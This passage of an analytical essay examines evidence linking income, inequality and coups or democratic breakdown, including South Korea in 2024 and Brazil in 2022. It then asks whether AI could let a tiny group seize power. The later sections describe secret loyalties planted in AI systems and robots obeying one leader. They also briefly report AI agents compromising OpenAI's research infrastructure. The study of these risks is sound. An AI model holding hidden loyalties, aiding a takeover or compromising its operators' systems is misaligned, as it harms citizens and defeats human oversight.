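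Even the direction of the relationship between coups and inequality is uncertain. Bjørnskov, Knoll and Rode (2022), in *A Time to Plot, a Time to Reap*, found that successful coups raised the poorest fifth's share of consumption and lowered the richest fifth's, while failed coups changed neither. The shift was larger when civilians led the coup. Inequality may make a coup more popular if the public expects the plotters to share more than the current government does, and plotters have less to promise when the government already shares generously.

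A direct test would need many countries that began paying everyone without also becoming richer or better governed. Suppose such payments cut the annual risk of a coup attempt from 5 per cent to 4. A researcher would need about 6,700 country-years with the payments and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, even if every year counted as an independent observation. That would take, for example, 100 countries in each group, observed for 67 years.

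## Seizures of power in rich countries

Przeworski and Limongi, citing Londregan and Poole, report that coups were 21 times as likely in the poorest countries as in the wealthiest between 1950 and 1982. Statistics on coups therefore mostly describe places very unlike the United States, or even China, which is now much richer than Mali or Niger. Research on how democracies end is more useful for rich countries. It covers elected leaders who make themselves dictators as well as armies that overthrow governments.

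### No democracy richer than Argentina

In their 1997 article, Przeworski and Limongi classified the governments of 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 as democracies or dictatorships, leaving out six countries that got at least half their income from oil. They grouped each country's years by its income per head in the previous year and counted how many democracies collapsed in each group. The table merges some of their groups. Incomes are in 1985 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

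| Income per head | Years of democracy | Democracies that fell | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% |

Only one democracy with an income per head above $6,000 fell, Argentina's in 1976. Its income per head the year before was $6,055, or between $18,000 and $19,000 at 2026 American prices. Above that level, 32 democracies lasted a combined 736 years and none fell. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 fell. Income per head in the United States was $18,095 in 1989, about three times Argentina's $6,055.

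Rich democracies also survived slumps. In countries with incomes below $2,000, twelve democracies fell after 107 years in which income had failed to grow. In those with incomes between $2,000 and $6,000, six fell after 120 such years. Above $7,000 there were again 107 such years, and no democracy fell. (The text of the article gives 252 crisis years above the Argentine threshold, but its own table has only about 136 above $6,000.)

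The threshold depends heavily on Argentina, which is an unusual case. Of the nine democracies that fell at incomes above $3,000, four were in Argentina. Without them, the highest income at which a democracy fell would be $4,034, in Uruguay in 1973. Chile's democracy fell the same year at almost the same income. *Level of Development and Democracy* addresses a long-running disagreement among political scientists about whether Latin America departs from the worldwide link between income and democracy. Before the 1976 coup, Argentina had hyperinflation, bombings and political kidnappings, so its income may be a poor guide to how secure its government was.

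### What can we learn from zero failures?

If rich democracies had fallen as often as democracies in general, at 2.4 per cent a year, there would have been about 18 failures in those 736 years. None occurred, so something protected them. But the risk may still have been above zero. If it had been 0.4 per cent a year, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A country that faced that risk for 50 years would have an 18 per cent chance of losing its democracy.

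Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats 736 years as 736 separate tests. Many of those years come from the same few Western countries, which were allies during the Cold War and traded mostly with one another. If each of the 32 democracies counts as a single test, the record is compatible with a chance of up to 9 per cent that a rich democracy would fall within 23 years, the average length of a test. The threshold is also just above the highest income at which a democracy fell, which guarantees that there are no failures above it. A researcher who had picked $5,000 in advance would have found two failures in 853 years, both in Argentina.

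It is also unclear whether a country needs to be rich by a fixed standard or only by the standards of its time. Przeworski and Limongi estimate, by what they call "rather heroic" extrapolation, that Germany's income per person was $1,474 when Hitler took power in 1933. That is low by post-war standards, but Germany was one of the world's leading industrial powers at the time.

The record contains almost no cases comparable to China. Outside the big oil exporters, dictatorships spent only 30 years in total at incomes above $7,000, and one of them became a democracy. Przeworski and Limongi also treat successive dictators as one continuous dictatorship, so their figures would not show one general overthrowing another.

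### Later cases

Przeworski later extended the data to 1999 and still found no fallen democracy richer than Argentina had been. Of the democracies that have fallen to military coups since then, Thailand has come closest to exceeding Argentina's income. Friedman gives Thailand's 2005 income as $7,500, below the Argentine level of about $11,000 in 2005 prices. Thailand had probably reached that level by its 2014 coup, though this depends on which price comparisons one uses.

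Hungary is harder to classify. It was clearly richer than Argentina had been when Viktor Orbán returned to office in 2010 and began to weaken the courts and the independent press. Some indices later stopped classing the country as a democracy, although several parties still contested its elections. Whether Hungary is an exception to the income threshold depends on whether a gradual decline counts as the fall of a democracy.

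Treisman (2023) argues in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that fears of a worldwide decline in democracy are exaggerated. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), puts the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States far below the risk in any democracy that has failed. It also finds that the recent rate of backsliding is not unusual and that the economic characteristics of today's democracies explain it well. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman attributes almost all of the recent deterioration to poorer countries with newer democratic institutions.

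Others are less reassured. In *The Danger is Real*, Mounk (2022) accuses Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao, who had written an optimistic article on why democracies survive, of trying to revive a dead consensus. A rich country can face all four of the threats to democracy that Lieberman and Mettler (2023) identify in *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context*: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, high and rising inequality, and executive aggrandisement, meaning leaders who expand their own powers.

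Treisman's estimate for the United States is much lower than Rau and Stokes's 8.4 per cent, but theirs is for democratic erosion, which usually stops short of a breakdown. Treisman's method also depends on the assumption that what kept rich democracies safe in the past will continue to do so.

### Did wealth protect them?

Rich democracies might have survived for reasons that also made them rich, or democracy might itself cause wealth. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared, 2008) raises both objections and tests the link between income and democracy in two ways. The first test compares each country with its own past, using country fixed effects like those in Gassebner and colleagues' study of coups. The second uses only changes in income that came from outside influences, such as growth in a country's trading partners. The link disappears in both tests. Acemoglu and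 his colleagues think some countries took a path centuries ago that led to both prosperity and democracy, while others took a path that led to neither.

A companion paper by the same four economists, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, analyzes transitions to and from democracy separately. It finds that high income neither turns dictatorships into democracies nor keeps democracies from becoming dictatorships, which contradicts Przeworski and Limongi's reading of their data.

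But comparing countries with their own past works badly for rich democracies, which matter most here. Suppose a country has the highest possible democracy score in 1960 and its income triples by 2000. Its score can't rise, so it counts as evidence that income makes no difference, even if the extra income made its democracy much safer. And if a country's democracy never fell, we can't tell from its history whether it would have fallen had the country been poorer.

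For today's rich democracies, the disagreement may not matter much in the short run. They have both the wealth and whatever old institutions or habits came with it, so they should be fairly safe on either view. But the disagreement matters a great deal for whether wealth from AI would add protection. If Acemoglu and his co-authors are right, tripling American incomes would not make American democracy any safer, and a poor country that AI made rich would be as vulnerable to a seizure of power as before.

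### Takeovers from the top

In richer democracies, the person who tries to seize power is usually already running the country. None of the coups and coup attempts since 2020 was in a rich democracy. In Hungary, an elected prime minister took away the courts' independence. In Uruguay, the richest democracy outside Argentina to fall in Przeworski and Limongi's data, the elected president ended democracy by closing parliament with the army's support. The main recent exception is the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, but President Erdoğan had already been expanding his powers and expanded them further afterwards. Unlike a colonel, a president can claim that the voters chose him, and self-coups succeed more often than coups.

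Income seems to protect less reliably against these takeovers than against coups. Treisman finds that backsliding is concentrated in poorer democracies, but in Rau and Stokes's study income had an effect under some methods but not others, while inequality predicted backsliding more consistently.

There is less evidence about growth. Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies fell at an annual rate of 5.2 per cent after income had failed to grow and 1.6 per cent after it had grown, but they did not separate coups from takeovers. Growth might affect the two differently. A boom gives officers less reason to overthrow a president, but it also makes him more popular, and a popular president may more easily get away with ignoring the courts. Neither of the two best-documented recent attempts happened during a slump. Brazil's economy grew by about 3 per cent in 2022, and South Korea's by about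 2 per cent in 2024.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024, and it ended about six hours later. The country's income per head that year was roughly three times the Argentine threshold, so martial law would have broken the record if it had lasted. Yoon maintains that he only wanted to warn the opposition-controlled parliament. A Seoul court ruled in February 2026 that he had sent troops there to paralyse it and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

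Yoon's ministers had little say. Shortly before the announcement, Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office, according to Kim's Associated Press report *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). Several of them, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, testified that Yoon told them his decision and did not ask for their views. He called nine others too late or not at all. In another case, prosecutors argued that Yoon had not planned a formal meeting and summoned extra ministers only when Han suggested it, to reach the quorum that would make the declaration look lawful. They charged Yoon with perjury for testifying otherwise, but the Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

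Some senior insiders had helped Yoon well before that night. In December 2026 an appeals court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The court reduced the sentences of Yoon and his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 23 years each and that of the head of military counterintelligence, Yeo In-hyung, to 10, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

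Further down the ranks, some soldiers obeyed and others stalled, and lawmakers broke through the blockade of parliament. At Yoon's trial, a colonel from the command that defends the capital testified that he had received an order to bring lawmakers out of the building, and that he had told a unit on its way there to stop and wait. A special forces battalion commander said he was loyal to his organisation, not to any one person.

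Some people obeyed Yoon even after he had plainly lost. Weeks after parliament impeached him, his presidential guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him, though most stood aside when the investigators returned. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for his use of the guards and his treatment of the cabinet.

In the most serious case, which is still on appeal, Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. Prosecutors have asked the appeals court for the death penalty. Xinhua's *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports that life imprisonment is the minimum sentence for leading an insurrection. The court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

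### Brazil after the 2022 election

Brazil is not a rich country, and its income per head in 2022 was probably only a little above the Argentine threshold. But what its military commanders did after that year's election is unusually well documented, because two of them described it to the police and later to the Supreme Court.

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In the weeks after, he showed the commanders of the armed forces draft decrees that would have kept him in power, according to Brasil de Fato's *Ex-comandantes de Exército e FAB confirmam golpismo de Bolsonaro* (2024). The army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Carlos Baptista Júnior, both told the police that they had refused to take part and that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, had shown support. The Brazilian Report (2024) reports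 that both men said Garnier had promised troops, and that Baptista Júnior recalled Bolsonaro getting "scared" when he saw how little military support he had.

They gave mostly legal and factual reasons. Baptista Júnior, who had followed the election on behalf of the armed forces, said he had told Bolsonaro that there was no sign of fraud, according to Congresso em Foco's *Íntegra do depoimento do ex-chefe da Aeronáutica sobre plano golpista de Bolsonaro*. According to Baptista Júnior's account in Preto no Branco, Freire Gomes argued against using emergency powers such as a state of siege as a pretext for a coup.

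Their accounts do not fully match. Baptista Júnior said that Freire Gomes had warned Bolsonaro he might have to arrest him. In May 2025 Freire Gomes told the Supreme Court that he had informed Bolsonaro the army would not join, but had never placed him under arrest (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Both statements could be true, since Freire Gomes could have warned Bolsonaro without arresting him. Freire Gomes also softened his account of Garnier, now saying that he had only shown "respect for the commander-in-chief" (World Socialist Web Site, 2025). The judge, Alexandre de Moraes, accused Freire Gomes of misleading either the police or the court. Moraes was hardly neutral, since Baptista Júnior testified that the meetings had included talk of arresting the judge.

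According to The Brazilian Report's *One step closer to Bolsonaro's coup trial*, Bolsonaro admitted in court that he had discussed exceptional measures with military leaders but denied intending a coup. Some officers were apparently ready to go further than their commanders. Prosecutors accused one group of planning to murder Lula, his running mate and Moraes. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in the capital, but the army did not join them.

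The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in 2025, along with Garnier and others at the centre of the plot, and sentenced him to 27 years. He is serving the sentence at home because of poor health. In 2026 Congress passed a law that could shorten his sentence and help more than 450 people jailed over the riots, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026). By 6 December six justices, including Moraes, had voted to uphold the law, enough for a majority. Nobody yet knows how much the law will shorten Bolsonaro's sentence, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026).

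### Why did they refuse?

Money can't explain why the three Brazilian commanders chose differently. They held equivalent posts and had much the same pay and pensions to lose, yet two refused and one offered troops. Comfortable careers may have made all three more cautious than a poorly paid lieutenant would have been, but neither of the two who refused is known to have cited money as a reason.

The law is a better explanation. It could have led officers to refuse because they thought the orders were wrong or because they were afraid of prison. That fear was realistic in South Korea, where courts had convicted the former dictator Chun Doo-hwan in 1996 for a coup that had succeeded. Officers in Brazil had much less to fear, because no court there had ever convicted a former president of attempting a coup. Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior refused anyway, which suggests that their own sense of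 what the armed forces should do was part of the reason. But they gave their reasons to police who were investigating a coup, so respect for the law was the safest motive to claim.

The explanation that people held back because they expected failure fits some of those involved better than others. It fits Bolsonaro, who seems to have lost his nerve when he counted his supporters, and it may fit the South Korean soldiers who moved slowly while the outcome was in doubt. It doesn't fit the presidential guards who protected Yoon after his impeachment, and it doesn't fit Freire Gomes very well. He commanded by far the largest of the three services, so the plot was likely to fail mainly because he refused to join it, though he may also have doubted that his own generals would follow him.

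South Korea is about three times as rich as Brazil and much less unequal, but in both countries some insiders helped with the attempt and others refused. Two failed attempts are too few to rule out an effect of wealth, and some leaders in other rich countries may never have tried because they could see that nobody would follow them. In Brazil, a great deal depended on who commanded the army. Bolsonaro had appointed all three commanders, and if he had put someone like Garnier in charge of the army, he might have had the troops he wanted.

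## Would insiders still matter once AI can do their work?

General Freire Gomes could stop Bolsonaro because he commanded the soldiers the plot needed. If most of them had been robots that obeyed the president directly, the general's refusal might have made no difference. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without human supporters, including in established democracies.

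### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, stall or tell the press. AI systems that outperformed the best human experts, together with robots that could do physical work, could take over all of these people's jobs.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three risk factors. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, for example if a head of state insisted that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Someone could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. A chief executive whose staff were mostly AI systems might order them to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation might later help design an army's robots. Or a few executives and officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them a large advantage in planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.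 Only the first two dangers require governments and armies to depend on AI.

Some of this could happen without a plot. In one of the report's invented scenarios, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on the system that will replace them, and managers overrule them because the limits would slow the work. In another, an army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority if they conflict. Nobody in these scenarios has to decide whether to join a coup, so the idea of a threshold belief doesn't apply. An engineer who gives way on a design question isn't risking prison or hoping for a prize, and a higher income probably wouldn't change his decision.

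In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson contrasts military robots with today's American soldiers. The soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so they would be unlikely to help a president carry out a coup. But current law might allow robots that simply follow the president's instructions. Davidson adds that a plotter might need to control only a tenth of the machines if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The idle machines would help the plotter by not resisting, as officers do when they stay in barracks.

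The remedies in the Forethought report involve sharing access to AI and oversight of it, not the income it produces. They include giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, checking AI models for secret loyalties, and tightening security so that even senior executives can't tamper with the models. This makes sense if a plotter needs no supporters, because paying people can't prevent a coup that doesn't depend on their help. Their incomes may matter while he still needs some of them.

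### How much of the work can AI do now?

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. That figure measures running time, not results, so an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea counts as a full workday. People still chose the research priorities and decided which systems to release, and agents did very little high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

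By November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models, but succeeded at 79 per cent of the work of monitoring training runs. A person who monitors training is well placed to notice anything odd that might point to a secret loyalty, and a company could hand that job to AI before AI could do most of its other research.

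Agents have also spread beyond the researchers. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now generates more than 85 per cent of their AI output with Codex, the company's agent. This shows which AI tool they use, but not how much of a lawyer's job AI can do.

Armies still depend heavily on people. When the Forethought report came out in April 2025, military AI systems only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for obeying the law. Drones have since become more common, but people still maintain and supply them, and no army has replaced its infantry with robots. The report quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. But it says that matching people at all physical tasks would require major technical advances.

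In late 2026, a plot inside an AI company would still need some of the staff, and a military coup would still need soldiers. The need for staff may end first. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### When a plot needs fewer people

AI will probably reduce the number of people a plotter needs before it removes the need for them entirely. Suppose a successful coup would bring its participants 100 in total but end a dividend worth 1 to every citizen. If the coup needs 1,000 insiders and they split the gains equally, each gets 0.1, much less than the dividend they lose. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 10 people, each gets 10, which is ten times the dividend.

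As with the colonel's dividend, the comparison matters only to someone whose refusal could stop the coup. One of ten plotters is much more likely to be such a person than one of 1,000, which weakens the apparent conclusion that a secure dividend would deter the large group but not the small one.

Let p be the chance of success if he joins, a the amount by which his help raises that chance, N the number of plotters and G the dividend. Ignoring punishment, he joins if

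p × 100/N > a × G

The left side is his expected share of the prize. The right side is the dividend multiplied by how much his joining raises the risk of losing it. If the coup would certainly fail without him, a equals p, and the dividend deters him if it is larger than his share of the prize. If the plotters have equal influence, each adds p/N to the chance of success, N cancels out, and the dividend deters him only if it is worth more than the whole prize.

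| Plotters | Share of the prize | Dividend that deters each, if the coup fails without him | Dividend that deters each, if influence is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column is probably closer to the truth for a large plot, in which almost anyone is replaceable, and the third column for a small one. If a plot shrank from 1,000 people to 10, the dividend needed to deter each member could therefore fall from about 100 to about 10, even though each would stand to gain a hundred times as much. A dividend of 1 would deter neither group, because it works only on a plot of more than 100 people in which every member could stop the coup by refusing.

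Diminishing returns also limit how tempting a small plot is. On the −1/income scale, raising a person's total income from 1 to 10 would increase his well-being by 0.9, and raising it from 1 to 100 would increase it by 0.99. That person would gain little more from ruling alone than from sharing the prize with nine others.

Small plots are easier to keep secret. One report may be enough to stop a plot, so a recruit can protect his share of the gains from AI by reporting it, even if the coup could have succeeded without his help. If each recruit has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 90 per cent for a plot of 10, 37 per cent for a plot of 100, and about 1 in 23,000 for a plot of 1,000. If shared wealth doubled each recruit's chance of reporting, the chance of staying secret would fall to 13 per cent for the plot of 100 but only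 to 82 per cent for the plot of 10. Encouraging whistleblowers by sharing wealth may therefore help most while many people have to know about a plot, and AI reduces that number.

AI also makes it harder for a plotter to keep his allies' trust. The Forethought report warns that after a coup, a leader could replace even his closest human supporters with AI systems. An insider who expects this should discount whatever the leader promises him. If he thinks he has a 1 in 20 chance of getting his share of 10, the promise is worth 0.5 to him, less than his dividend. The plotter could reassure his allies by giving each of them lasting control over some of the AI systems, but he would then be sharing the power he wanted for himself.

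### Job losses, income and expectations

As long as plotters still need people, the evidence on coups is of some use. The Forethought report predicts that AI will cause upheaval through job losses, rivalry between countries and new disputes, such as whether AI systems should have rights. It relies on Gassebner and colleagues, who link political instability to coups, and on Haggard and Kaufman, who link crises and inequality to the weakening of democracies. This evidence supports the claim that upheaval is dangerous, but not the claim that AI will cause the kind of upheaval these researchers studied.

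The evidence on slumps is a reason to protect people, including insiders, from sudden job losses. Take an engineer who earns 10 a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. A job for life is worth 100 to him. Joining a coup that has a 0.5 chance of success, and would give him a prize worth 60 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, is worth 30, so he refuses. But if he learns that AI will take his job next year and leave him with a dividend of 1 a year, staying loyal is worth 10 + 9 = 19, and he joins. This assumes that he would keep his income under either government if he stayed out. A dividend of about 2.2 a year, less than a quarter of his salary, would be enough to keep him loyal.

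The comparison with a slump is imperfect because Kim's weather-related slumps hit poor farming countries and usually passed, while a job lost to AI might never come back. In many of the models, a lasting loss is less dangerous than a temporary one because it also lowers what a plotter could gain by seizing power. But AI could permanently cut the engineer's income while making the company or state he works for much more valuable. He may also feel he has to act soon, because a plot won't need his help once he has lost his job.

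There is less reason to expect a high average income to protect against coups. If each doubling of income cut the risk of a coup by a quarter, as Baker and colleagues estimate, a tenfold rise in income would cut a 5 per cent annual risk to about 1.9 per cent. But that estimate comes from economies in which rulers needed workers and soldiers. People in those countries usually became more skilled and harder to replace as incomes rose, whereas AI could make a country richer by making people easier to replace.

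Sharing the gains widely might help most against an elected leader who takes over gradually, since Rau and Stokes found that more equal countries had less democratic erosion. That finding is less applicable if he can win votes with AI that nobody else has. Davidson describes this in the AXRP interview as an advantage in the long contest between a leader and the institutions that limit him. A leader could also take credit for an AI dividend and use his popularity to weaken those institutions, in which case sharing the gains might even help him.

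As long as soldiers still have to guess what other soldiers will do, their expectations may matter more than any payment. The Forethought report, drawing on Singh, suggests that AI could help a plotter convince an army that he has already won, especially if all its officers rely on the same AI system for advice. Under the threshold formula, a dividend would do little to keep officers loyal once they believed he had won. Having several independent AI advisers would help more than a dividend, because officers could compare their advice.

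### When a plot needs almost nobody

Robots that follow orders don't need to guess which side will win, so an army of them would have no coordination problem. A colonel's pay and his view of the coup's chances wouldn't matter. The plotter would still have to worry about whether the machines would obey him. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. As the Forethought report points out, a plotter who relied on AI systems with hidden aims might win power and then lose it to them.

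That fear might deter some plotters for a while, as fear of disloyal officers does now. But AI companies are trying, for good reasons, to make their systems more reliable. More reliable systems would also be more useful to a plotter, unless they refused illegal orders.

The public would also lose some of its power to resist a coup. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on citizens' wages and spending, and 10% from AI companies. A strike by half the citizens would cut its revenue by 45%. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cut it by 5%. The Forethought report compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by natural resources to become less accountable to their citizens. Rulers who no longer needed people's taxes would also have less reason to help people prosper.

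The oil studies give this comparison only limited support. Most found no link between oil and coups, and Nordvik's results suggest that oil's effect depends on whether a government needs a large army to guard its wells. Data centres might resemble onshore oil because they are on land and easy to attack, but if machines guarded them, there would be no large army that might turn on the government. That might mean fewer ordinary coups and a ruler whom nobody inside the state could remove. Oil states also need soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace, so their history may understate how unaccountable a government with a large AI income could become.

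Even if AI could replace them, a few people might still be able to stop a coup if the law gave them a veto. The Forethought report proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to seize power, and that orders should pass through several officials or require their approval.

The risk would depend partly on how many officials had to approve an order. Suppose five officials each have an even chance of approving an illegal order and decide independently. The order goes through about 3 per cent of the time if all five must agree, but half the time if any three are enough. Requiring all five to approve would also let each of them stop a coup. As in a small plot, if they split a coup worth 100 equally, the threat of losing a dividend would deter each official only if the dividend was worth more than 20 to them. A universal dividend is unlikely to be that large, so it would make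 more sense to choose officials for their integrity and make it hard for a president to replace them.

The people in charge of the AI would still have to want power. Most of them would already be rich, and by MacAskill's reasoning, they should prefer a guaranteed share of a very large pie to a gamble on all of it. The Forethought report also appeals to powerful people's self-interest, arguing that everyone has a reason to support safeguards while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. The report also suggests that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, so preventing such opportunities may deter people whom no amount of income would satisfy.

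### Would the payments last?

Politicians and companies have proposed several ways to share AI wealth. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). His office estimates that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. President Trump has said that he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom (Hembree, 2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*), and the British MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend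 Fund (*A Piece of the Machine*). OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have also published ideas, according to Cameron (2026), whose *Silicon Valley Socialism* criticises the idea of a public fund. But Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit.

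A payment of $1,000 a year is less than 1 per cent of an American colonel's salary, so at first it would hardly affect his decision. The Sanders fund could matter more for the power it would give whoever controlled it. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, seven commissioners who would use the fund's voting shares to influence the AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes their influence as sweeping. An independent commission might stop a company's executives from misusing AI, but a president who filled it with loyalists would gain a large say in the most important AI companies.

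*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares such plans by how much control they give citizens over the machines and companies that produce the income. Under a universal basic income, the government sends everyone cash. Under a public fund, the government owns the shares and can vote with them. Under what the paper calls universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves. The arrangement that gives citizens the most control is a thought experiment in which each citizen could switch off some of the machines, much as workers can now go on strike. A citizen who shut down his machines alone would lose income and change little, so the switches would work only if many people used them together.

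A common worry is that a government might stop cash payments once it no longer needed anyone's labour. Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic, because nearly every rich country already supports many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. This is only partly reassuring, because pensioners vote, the workers who pay for pensions expect to draw them one day, and governments still need those workers. None of these conditions would necessarily hold if people who controlled a fully automated economy seized power.

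The payments would deter less if people doubted they would last. If the engineer who is about to lose his job thinks there is only an even chance that his dividend will continue, it would have to be about 4.4 a year instead of 2.2 to keep him loyal. The courts might not help him much, since contracts over future income usually aren't enforceable under common law, according to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*. That essay argues that rival powers should agree to share resources early, before anyone knows who will come out ahead. Once one side is clearly winning, it has little reason to offer such a deal, and a reader of the essay objects that the winner may not keep a deal it made earlier.

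Payments that depend on the AI companies' success could also fall at a bad time. The LSE students point out that governments often pay to keep their armies loyal but can't afford to in a downturn, when soldiers have the most to complain about. An AI fund could have the same problem. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if their value fell. Even so, if the fund lost half its value, a 5 per cent dividend would fall from about $1,000 a person to about $500. Basing the payments on the fund's average value over several years would make the fall more gradual.

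Shares in people's own names may seem safer than a promise of cash, because a government would have to confiscate them openly. But an insider who expected the new rulers to leave his shares alone would have less reason to oppose a coup. People might also come to trust a payment that had survived recessions and changes of government, but AI may develop too quickly to allow much time for that. A dividend that began in January 2027 would be only 14 months old in March 2028.
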